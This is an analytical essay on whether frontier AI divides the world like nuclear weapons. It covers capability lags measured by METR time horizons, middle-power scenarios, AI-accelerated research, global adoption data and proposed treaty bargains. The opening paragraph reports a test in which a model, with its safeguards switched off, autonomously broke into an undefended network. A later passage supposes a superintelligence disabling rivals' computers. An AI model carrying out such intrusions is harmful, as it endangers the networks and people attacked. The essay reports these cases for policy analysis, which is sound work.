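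The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The sample was also small. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 80% would do the same in about one of every 15 sets of 12 attempts.

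A sudden jump in results like this one doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Suppose that breaking into a network takes 30 steps and the attacker has to get them all right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in 800 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will succeed in 86% of attempts. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so this calculation is too simple, but it shows how gradual progress can look like a threshold when a task is long and counts only if it is finished.

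AI has thresholds, and a government on the wrong side of one may be in serious danger. If its attackers have a model that can get into its networks and its defenders don't, the defenders won't know which vulnerabilities to fix. But there are many such thresholds, each for a particular task, and followers cross them too. While most states without nuclear weapons in 1970 still don't have them, a country that trails the AI leader by six months will have a model comparable to the leader's current one in six months, by which time the leader will have a model that can do harder tasks.

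The model in the test also attacked a network that nobody was defending, so the test doesn't show how a good attacker fares against a defender whose model is slightly worse. Such a defender has some advantages, because it knows its own network, can watch for intruders, and can install fixes that others have made with better models.

### What a few months' lag costs

The effect of a lag depends on how fast the leader is moving. The best-known measure of that speed is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives a model many tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half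 the time at tasks that take a person ten hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. If the leader's horizon is *H*<sub>0</sub> today, then in *t* months it will be *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup>. A follower *L* months behind has the horizon that the leader had *L* months ago, so the leader's is longer by a factor of

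2<sup>*L*/3.6</sup>

The best public models now have horizons of up to about 27 hours. The table applies the formula to three lags: the rough average for open-weight models, those models' lag in hacking, and the lag that DeepSeek researchers feared if they could no longer learn from American models' outputs. The last column uses the slower seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

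| Lag | Leader's horizon is longer by a factor of | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours | Factor if horizons doubled every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.8 hours | 2.4 |

Because progress has sped up, the same lag in time now means a larger gap in capability. When the leader's horizon doubled every seven months, a follower four months behind would have had two-thirds of that horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same follower would have less than half, even if it had made no mistakes and faced no new restrictions.

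The doubling time is fairly reliable for these tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change would mean that horizons grow by a factor of between 4.8 and 6.9 in nine months. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

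Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor is also not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026) calculates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The irregularity is mostly in tasks of two to 30 minutes, so it matters less for models that can already do tasks lasting hours.

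### Why this is not a measure of power or wealth

A country whose AI has half the leader's time horizon isn't therefore half as rich or strong, partly because its workers can often split a 27-hour task into two or three shorter ones and check the results in between. This is slower and less convenient, but they still get the task done.

METR's tasks are also mostly ones where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Much of what ministries, generals and company boards do is closer to this judgement-based work than to a programming exercise.

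Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the benchmark is a poor guide even to technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This wouldn't affect the table much if the benchmark overstated every model's horizon by the same factor, because the error would cancel out when one horizon is divided by another. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. This would matter more, because if useful ability grows more slowly, a follower loses less by being a few months late.

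The calculation also makes followers look better off than they are, because it ignores how much AI each country can run. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and considers this more important than a few months' lead in research. More chips let a country run more AI workers in its offices, laboratories and armed forces.

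Power and wealth also depend on things other than AI models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in models is supposed to become military domination, and why people who expect that pay so little attention to factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. Forethought, the research group that published Parrack's paper, argues that most of what AI needs to be productive lies outside the United States, so a large part of the gains could go to other countries. Those countries would get these gains only if they had access to frontier AI.

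### Four worlds for a middle power

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment researchers Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) ask when a country without a frontier model has most to fear, rather than whether AI is a threshold technology in general. Their answer depends on the speed of progress at the frontier and on what they call the frontier premium.

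They call the combination of fast progress and a large premium Chokepoint World. The names of their other three scenarios suggest where each belongs:

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | **Adopt for Advantage.** Good models are easy to get, and countries gain by putting them to use | **Tiered Access.** The best models stay well ahead, and access to them depends on status |
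| Fast progress | **Transform or Die.** Everyone can get strong models, and countries that change slowly fall behind | **Chokepoint World.** A few developers pull away and Washington decides who may use their models |

In Chokepoint World, large amounts of compute produce large gains, developers learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, and export controls preserve the American lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese models then grows quickly. Models become so useful to hackers and armed forces that security agencies push to limit who can have them, and the world divides into AI haves and have-nots. Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the June order against Anthropic as an early sign of such a regime.

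One of the four scenarios is expected to divide the world into AI haves and have-nots, and it requires several developments at once. Some of these are under way. AI progress is fast, and American companies have become stricter about distillation. But the gap between American and Chinese models has not grown rapidly so far.

The researchers say that the two variables are not fully independent, because scaling up compute may produce both rapid progress and an advantage for the leader. The lag formula also links them. If a follower stays the same number of months behind while progress speeds up, the difference in ability widens, and the premium may grow too. The world could therefore drift towards Chokepoint World even if nobody tightened controls.

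A country may also be in more than one of these worlds at once, because the premium differs between uses. It is probably small for translating documents and large for defending a power grid. A government using the scheme would have to apply it separately to its schools, factories and cyber defences.

Much of the European argument about AI depends on the size of the premium. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, wants Europe to run a "marathon" of adoption, for which it would need the most useful models rather than the most powerful ones. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks the assumption that frontier models are at the core of all economic value, and also Leicht's advice that Europe should tie its industry to American developers. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, agree with Caudron that middle powers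 can compete and even lead in adoption, but they mean the adoption of frontier AI. Europe would lose little by following Caudron's plan if the premium is small, but if it is large, even successful adoption would leave European companies using the wrong models.

### The superintelligence exception

Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception to their claim that AI's value is a matter of degree. They write that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, which would make AI something a country either has or lacks. But they call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, and they add that AI has strategic value well before that point, whereas the first steps towards a nuclear bomb have none.

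The usual route to such an advantage is AI that speeds up AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the strong claim that once AI does most of the research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow until it is decisive. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, doesn't assume superintelligence, but he thinks middle powers would never catch up if AI could rapidly improve itself and model development continued to require enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital.

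AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

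AI progress could double in speed without becoming a runaway process. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Progress keeps accelerating without extra chips only if the loop as a whole is strong enough. Suppose a gain of 10 points in ability leads to a second gain of 12. The next will be 14.4, and progress will keep speeding up. If the second gain is only 8, the next will be 6.4, and the gains will keep shrinking and add up to no more than 50 points. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to. The second could still fail if researchers run short of chips for experiments, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

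Even a runaway process wouldn't automatically leave followers further behind in time. A rival four months behind the leader would also have AI that speeds up its research, four months later. But if the doubling time fell to one month, a four-month lag would mean a factor of 16 instead of 2.2. And if the leader's advantage also came from having far more chips, as Segal and Parrack expect, the rival might fall more than four months behind.

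The leader would then need to use its advantage decisively before others caught up. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. A superintelligent system might find ways to stop rivals, such as disabling their computers, that American leaders lacked or were unwilling to use. But it might still need time to build factories and weapons. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of strength.

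If the exception came true, the result would not look much like the nuclear order. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several of them protect allies that don't. A decisive lead in superintelligence might belong to a single government or company. Nuclear powers such as Britain, France and China would then be have-nots, along with countries like Portugal that have no nuclear weapons.

### How fast institutions change

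Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. The three now put more weight on reform. They want institutions to change a great deal and treat the obstacles to AI's benefits as something a society can work on.

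*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose discovering a drug takes four years without AI and testing it takes six. If the leading country's AI cuts discovery to one year and a follower's weaker AI cuts it to two, the leader needs seven years in total and the follower eight. The leader discovers the drug in half the time, but its patients get it only an eighth sooner. If the follower also found a safe way to run trials in four years, it would need six years in total, one fewer than the leader.

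On this view, a government can do a good deal to improve its position, since no foreign company or export control can stop it from reforming its own trials, schools or procurement rules. A rich country with slow institutions could have full access to frontier models and still benefit less from AI than a well-run neighbour with an older model.

The argument is weaker for the contests that worry Leicht. A hospital has to wait for regulators before it uses a new drug, but a criminal can use a new hacking model immediately. Slow institutions therefore delay AI's benefits more than its dangers. They also weaken a country's defenses. A hospital that takes six months to install a software fix will stay exposed for most of that time, even if it had the world's best model to find the flaw.

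## Does AI divide people and firms as well as states?

Nuclear technology divides countries from each other but creates few haves and have-nots inside them. Nobody privately owns an atomic bomb. Nuclear power stations have owners, but everyone connected to the grid can use the electricity. An American security guarantee protects a Japanese pensioner as much as a Japanese minister.

People and firms adopt AI individually. A law office in Lagos may use a frontier model all day while the shop next door has never tried a chatbot. Nigeria has no frontier model of its own, but we can predict little from that about what either business gains from AI.

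### How many people use AI, and where

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of AI use, covering 147 economies. It counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. They made up 18.8% of that age group in the second quarter of 2026, or about a billion people, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest figures. The share was 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st even though its companies make most of the leading models.

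The table adds the earlier figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Global North is roughly the rich countries, and the Global South is the rest.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's share divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
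| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has hardly changed because use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the whole period. The figures also imply that roughly two-thirds of AI users live in the Global South, which has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people.

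*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft calculates these numbers. Microsoft starts with the share of Windows users who visit sites such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, multiplies it by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, and scales the result up to include phones. The last step assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their other internet use, which is hard to check where most people have only a phone. Microsoft has limited data for Russia, Iran and parts of China. It also pools some countries with little data, so Burundi, Eritrea and Ethiopia all have the same figure.

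Other methods give different estimates of AI use. In Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses national surveys, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, nearly twice Microsoft's figure. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) counts visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, mostly OECD members. On average, visitors rose from 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% a year later. This method misses AI built into other software. The true level of use could therefore be far above Microsoft's estimate, but the ranking of countries seems more reliable. Singapore ranks first by website visitors and second in Microsoft's list, behind the United Arab Emirates.

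Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, not just how many use it. Its index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use per person scores 1. In September 2025 Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Singapore used Claude 17 times as much as India per working-age person, but by Microsoft's count the share of people using AI was only about four times as high in Singapore as in India. Some of the difference may be because Indians prefer other chatbots. But it also suggests that counting users understates the divide, since one person may ask a chatbot a question a week while another has it write software all day. Anthropic (2026) found no sign that countries with low use were catching up or falling further behind between August and November 2025.

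### Why poorer countries use AI less

A person needs electricity, an internet connection and some basic skills before a chatbot is any use. Microsoft's figures show the Global South behind on all three:

| Share of people with | Global North | Global South | North's share divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
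| Generative AI use, early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

About 23% of the Global South's internet users used AI in early 2026. If the South had the same share of people online as the North, and 23% of internet users there still used AI, its overall rate of AI use would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half of the gap with the North. This estimate is rough because the internet figures are older than the AI figures and cover people of all ages.

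Misra, Wang and colleagues examined the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those they could measure individually. Only 9% of working-age people there used AI, compared with 17% across their full set of economies. Among people with internet access, however, 23% used AI, slightly more than the 20% elsewhere. The share was 33% in Pakistan and 34% in Zambia. They conclude that the main barrier is a lack of access rather than a lack of demand.

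That is probably too optimistic about people who are still offline. The first people to get online in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than their neighbours, and many of those who try AI are students. Both Anthropic and *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people in poorer countries use chatbots more for schoolwork than people in richer ones. Even with a connection, a farmer who can't read would not use a chatbot as much as a university student does.

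AI use rises strongly with national income, but income doesn't fully determine it. In the first half of 2025, a quarter of working-age people in Jordan used AI, compared with 17% in Japan, where average income was more than seven times as high.

Language is a further barrier. Models learn from text, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little of it online. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) found that 9.9% of people used AI in countries where one of these low-resource languages dominates, against 21.3% elsewhere. Most of the gap disappeared after adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age. About two percentage points remained, so use might be a fifth higher without the language barrier. The uncertainty range for that increase is 4% to 38%, and two of the paper's four methods could not quite rule out that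 language has no effect. The classification of countries is also crude. It counts Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource and Benin as high-resource, though French is the official language of both.

The barrier has fallen quickly for larger languages. Microsoft reports that in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% on a general-knowledge test in English but 50% in Japanese. Two years later, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder version. The share of Japanese people using AI rose by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft thinks the models' better Japanese helped. Developers have less to gain from improving their models' Chichewa, one of the main languages of Malawi, and much less text to train them on.

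### Prices and data centres

In 2025 the standard paid version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month. A year's subscription equaled 0.4% of GDP per person in Germany, 10% in India and 40% in Malawi. OpenAI's most expensive personal plan, at $200 a month, cost almost as much in a year as India's GDP per person.

Most people don't need to pay to use AI. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both have free versions. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, under $5, and that November it began offering the plan free for a year. The price of a given level of ability also falls fast. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Price therefore keeps few people with an internet connection from using AI at all, but it is more of an obstacle to using the best models or running them for hours at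 a time.

Data centres are far more concentrated than users. The United States and China had 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft figures from November 2025 reported by the Russian translation site InoSMI. This concentration has little effect on who can use a chatbot today, because answers travel across borders in a fraction of a second. A larger share of people use AI in Norway and Ireland than in the United States. The concentration matters more for control, because a country without data centres depends on other countries for hosted access.

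### Lack explains more of the gap than denial

Most of the present difference in how many people use AI comes from a lack of what people need to use it. Indians and Nigerians can use Claude and ChatGPT, so their low use can't be due to a refusal to serve them. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* attributes low use to weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions.

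China is the largest country that OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve, but many more people there began using AI once they had a good Chinese chatbot. The share of people in China who use AI rose from 8% before DeepSeek released its popular model in January 2025 to 20% by the middle of that year, which was above the world average.

Denial of access may matter more in Russia, where OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT. Microsoft estimated AI use there at 7.6% in the first half of 2025, less than half the 16.7% in Mexico, which has almost the same GDP per person. Russians have chatbots from Sberbank and others, which Microsoft includes in its count, but these may not have been good enough to close the gap. The gap could also be due to Microsoft's poor data on Russia.

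A large gap in AI use can grow without anyone being denied access. In the United States, OpenAI offers the same free chatbot to rich and poor households. Yet USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) cites a June 2025 Census Bureau survey in which 40.2% of people in households earning under $25,000 reported AI use in their household over the previous two months, compared with 76.7% in households earning at least $150,000. The ratio, 1.9, is slightly larger than the one between the Global North and South, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. Richer households may also have more members who could use AI.

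In all these figures, a student in Shanghai with a free chatbot counts as much as an American security firm with Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures therefore can't show how many people are denied the best models. Denial could account for more of the gap in use of those models than of the gap in basic use.

### Who gets which model

Even people in the same job differ in their use of AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers used generative AI. Much of this difference must come from choice, habit or an employer's rules, since people doing similar work in one country can generally buy the same products.

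Users also differ in the models they use. Anthropic (2026) reports that 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, used the company's more expensive Opus models, compared with 10% of conversations in its chat and office products. Among work conversations outside Claude Code, tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much text, including the model's own reasoning, as tasks from the worst-paid third. Well-paid professionals are more likely to use AI, and they also use more of it for each task.

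Sellers and governments also divide people and firms through formal rules. The June 2026 order against Anthropic sorted people by nationality, and Anthropic's rule against Chinese-controlled companies sorts firms by ownership. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to verify a government identity document before they can build software on certain advanced models. Even an honest developer can't pass this check without an accepted document.

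Trusted-customer programmes go further by requiring applicants to show that they deserve access. A large bank has lawyers and security staff who can fill in the forms and meet the requirements. A three-person security firm in Nairobi might use the model just as responsibly but find that much harder to prove, and the developer refuses it because it lacks credentials. Such programmes may widen the gap between large and small firms even if developers apply the same rules to everyone.

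Nuclear laboratories vet people too, but hardly anyone outside them has a use for enriched uranium. Frontier AI has many more potential customers, so similar vetting affects far more people. For now, though, the strictest checks apply mainly to hacking and biology.

### Electricity, the internet or the bomb?

Ordinary AI use seems to be spreading much more like electricity or the internet than like nuclear weapons. No country has become a nuclear power since North Korea's test in 2006, whereas the share of working-age people using AI rose from 15.1% to 18.8% in about a year. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI within three years, a faster start than the internet or the smartphone had. AI had the advantage of running on phones and networks that people already had.

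The divide between North and South also fits a pattern in which older technologies have smaller gaps. The share of people with electricity is 1.1 times as high in the North as in the South. The ratio is 1.4 for internet access and 1.8 for AI use. If AI follows the same path as earlier technologies, its ratio should shrink as use in the North levels off.

The gap in AI use between US states may already be closing. Anthropic found that Claude use grew faster in states where it had been low, and estimates that use per person could even out across states in two to five years. Important twentieth-century technologies took about half a century to do the same. But the estimate is extrapolated from only three months of change, and use did not converge across countries in that period. Catching up can also be very slow. Electricity has been on sale since the 1880s, and 11% of people in the Global South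 still don't have it.

The internet is a better comparison than electricity in one respect, which is that the quality of access varies. A kilowatt-hour runs a lamp equally well in Nairobi and Oslo, but people can do very different work with a slow phone connection than with a fast fibre line, though both count as internet access. AI users are also divided by the quality and amount of AI they use, and that division could grow even if everyone gets a free chatbot. The division would begin to resemble the nuclear order if developers or governments extended their vetting of users from hacking and biology to ordinary work, so that a firm could not buy the best model even if it was willing to pay.

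## Could a nuclear-style bargain share AI's benefits?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civil nuclear technology to countries without nuclear weapons if they agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Several writers have proposed a similar exchange for AI. Countries that accept limits on building or using the most dangerous systems would receive chips, hosted access or other help from those who hold frontier AI.

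Both sides of a bargain need something to trade. Sweden, West Germany and Japan could all have built a bomb, so the nuclear powers had reason to offer them something in return for promising not to. Most countries couldn't build a frontier model. If Malawi promised not to train one, the United States would be no safer and would have little reason to offer anything in return. The countries best placed to bargain are those with money, electricity or factories that the holders of frontier AI need.

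### Restraint in exchange for access

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes an international agreement modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and stop non-members from undermining either effort. The benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation and might include subsidised use of frontier models, help with adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, or cash. The United States and its allies could credibly threaten exclusion because, by O'Keefe's figures, they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

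In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) call their version of this bargain NPT+. A few great powers would keep advanced AI and agree on norms for using it. Other countries would go without the technology but receive some of its economic benefits, for instance through hosted access. Emery-Xu et al. consider this the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology, largely because it lets the great powers keep their lead.

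The idea of an IAEA for AI dates from spring 2023, when Sam Altman and two other OpenAI co-founders proposed one for superintelligence, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University worked out a detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access. To give countries a reason to comply, members of a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed to meet the agency's standards.

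| Proposal | What the holders give up | What other members give up | Who checks | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Some freedom in developing AI, and the cost of the shared benefits | The freedom to offer developers laxer rules | Experts from a central body, fellow members and, informally, American intelligence and diplomats | They lose access to frontier chips and models |
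| NPT+ | Some freedom in using AI, and the cost of compensation | Building advanced AI themselves | Mainly the great powers, by tracking goods that cross borders | Export controls apply to them whether or not they consent |
| IAEA for AI | Secrecy about large training runs | The same | The agency, at first remotely and perhaps later inside data centres | Nothing, unless a chip agreement backs the agency |
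| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip sales to countries that don't comply | The freedom to leave training unregulated and chips untracked | The same agency | They can't buy advanced chips in quantity until they comply |

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a country that followed the rules buy the chips to train a frontier model, if it could afford them. A have-not could therefore become a have, at least in principle. NPT+ is meant to prevent such purchases and offers have-nots only compensation.

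### Would such a club make the ranking permanent?

Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if only some nations may hold transformative AI, there is "probably no way to avoid a stratified international system". Belfield expects similar complaints about his proposed agreement, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent its conditions. He replies that American chip controls already divide the world and are likely to stay, while his agreement would give excluded countries a way back in. A country's status would depend on its current rules, whereas under the NPT it depends on whether the country had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967.

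That reply is reasonable for China, which in 2024 faced a nearly complete ban on the best chips. It is weaker for countries like Portugal or Kenya, which can now buy chips without proving anything about their AI laws. The Secure Chips Agreement would give them a new obligation in return for chip access they mostly already have.

China also complicates all the club proposals. Belfield thinks his agency would more likely begin with only American allies, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of espionage. But then a country that refused the club's conditions could still download a Chinese open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier. In the nuclear case, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT together and jointly restricted exports, so a country they both refused had few other suppliers.

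Hatz reports a similar worry from a study by Boudreaux and co-authors. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the NPT became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. On this view, China has little reason to sign an agreement that preserves an American lead.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to avoid a privileged class by restraining everyone. The draft agreement would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI, so those ahead could not extend their lead. But this would require far more of the United States and China than a club would, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers limited the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.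 Major powers banned biological weapons in the 1970s, but they already had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the Soviet Union broke the ban.

### Can each side trust the other?

NPT+ needs the least checking, because it is easier to track goods moving between countries than to find out what each country does with them. The other proposals depend on what happens inside data centres, and O'Keefe doesn't know whether inspectors could check that at an acceptable cost. He thinks his scheme would work best if private companies did most of the development and governments regulated them in good faith. But a government might regulate its national champion leniently, or build frontier AI itself and prefer not to be inspected.

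Belfield argues that inspectors can monitor AI training as they monitor uranium enrichment, answering the common objection that AI is software and leaves them nothing to look at. The finished model may be intangible, but training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. However, counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, and Belfield's plan for finding out relies partly on remote checks that still need trials. Nuclear inspections also developed slowly. The IAEA's model agreement on them came some 13 years after the agency was founded. AI could change a great deal in that time, since the design behind today's language models was invented less than 13 years ago.

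The poorer members have to trust the holders too. O'Keefe admits that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear benefits have disappointed. The NPT's promise of civil technology includes no amounts, so nobody can show that a supplier has fallen short. An AI agreement could promise a country a specific amount, such as the continuous use of 10,000 H100s, and the country would notice if it got only 6,000.

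Either side could break even a precise promise, and it is hard to protect both against that at once. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. He therefore wants benefits that would be useless to a recipient that leaves. Hosted access qualifies because the owner can switch it off, but that also leaves the recipient unprotected if the owner's government changes its mind.

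Special chips might ease this problem. Belfield describes chips that stop working, or work badly, unless they keep receiving a signed approval, and he mentions that several parties could share control. If Kenya had such chips and a board of many countries issued the approvals, Kenya could not leave the agreement and keep using them, and Washington could not cut Kenya off on its own. But O'Keefe notes that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would resist a government determined to defeat them.

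Emery-Xu and colleagues expect pressure on any such club from sellers as well as from the countries left out. After the Cold War, a strict Western export-control group called CoCom gave way to a looser one, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China is the same kind of pressure. The researchers also think a club keeps the world safe only if its members eventually see little point in taking further risks for better AI. The superpowers came to see little point in more warheads once each could survive an attack and strike back, but AI developers have shown no sign of reaching a similar point.

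### A standards body instead

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits how well governments enforce them. It doesn't decide which countries may have airlines. If a government's oversight is poor, other countries may refuse to let its airlines land.

Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an AI body on this model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify a whole jurisdiction, such as Brazil, rather than inspect each developer. Other states could refuse to import products made with an uncertified jurisdiction's AI, or to sell that jurisdiction specialised chips. Each government would keep control of its own industry, and auditors would mainly examine its regulator. The disadvantage is that auditors could find the regulator competent and still learn little about whether the government has a secret military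 project.

This model creates no permanent classes of countries, since any country can earn a certificate. But the aviation agency doesn't provide aircraft, and a well-regulated country may still be too poor to buy any. Similarly, AI certification would help a country that others refuse to supply because they don't trust its rules, but not one that lacks electricity or money.

Governments may also end up with several bodies instead of one. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single agency could not handle the variety of problems AI raises or manage the UN's divided membership. The Carnegie Endowment likewise expects a patchwork of institutions with different functions. Separate bodies are easier to start, but a country could join those that benefit it and avoid those that restrict it, which would make it hard to enforce a bargain that trades restraint for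 access.

### The clubs that exist

The clubs governments have formed ask members for loyalty more than restraint. Pax Silica, an American-led group, aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and the rival group China started in July.

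Washington may not tolerate that for long. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, describes signing Pax Silica as a commitment that is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It was unclear whether officials would send it. Brookings points out that this wording could cover an independent project by American allies as well as China's organisation. The NPT, by contrast, left its members free to buy reactors from either superpower.

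### Trading for access

A country without a treaty could make its own bargain. AI companies need sites and electricity for their data centres, and some countries have both. Anton Leicht advises middle powers to pursue such deals. He told the interviewer Tom Reed that they should also try to own bottlenecks, meaning things that remain scarce when intelligence is cheap. For example, an AI may design a new drug, but someone still has to test and manufacture it.

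In the same interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Leicht says a developer might want data centres abroad to be less dependent on one country and less exposed to American voters' hostility to new data centres. The host would have to build quickly, and he considers 18 to 24 months realistic for a large site. His cost estimates elsewhere imply about $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, mostly for chips. The developer or its investors would normally pay that, while the host supplied land, permits and power.

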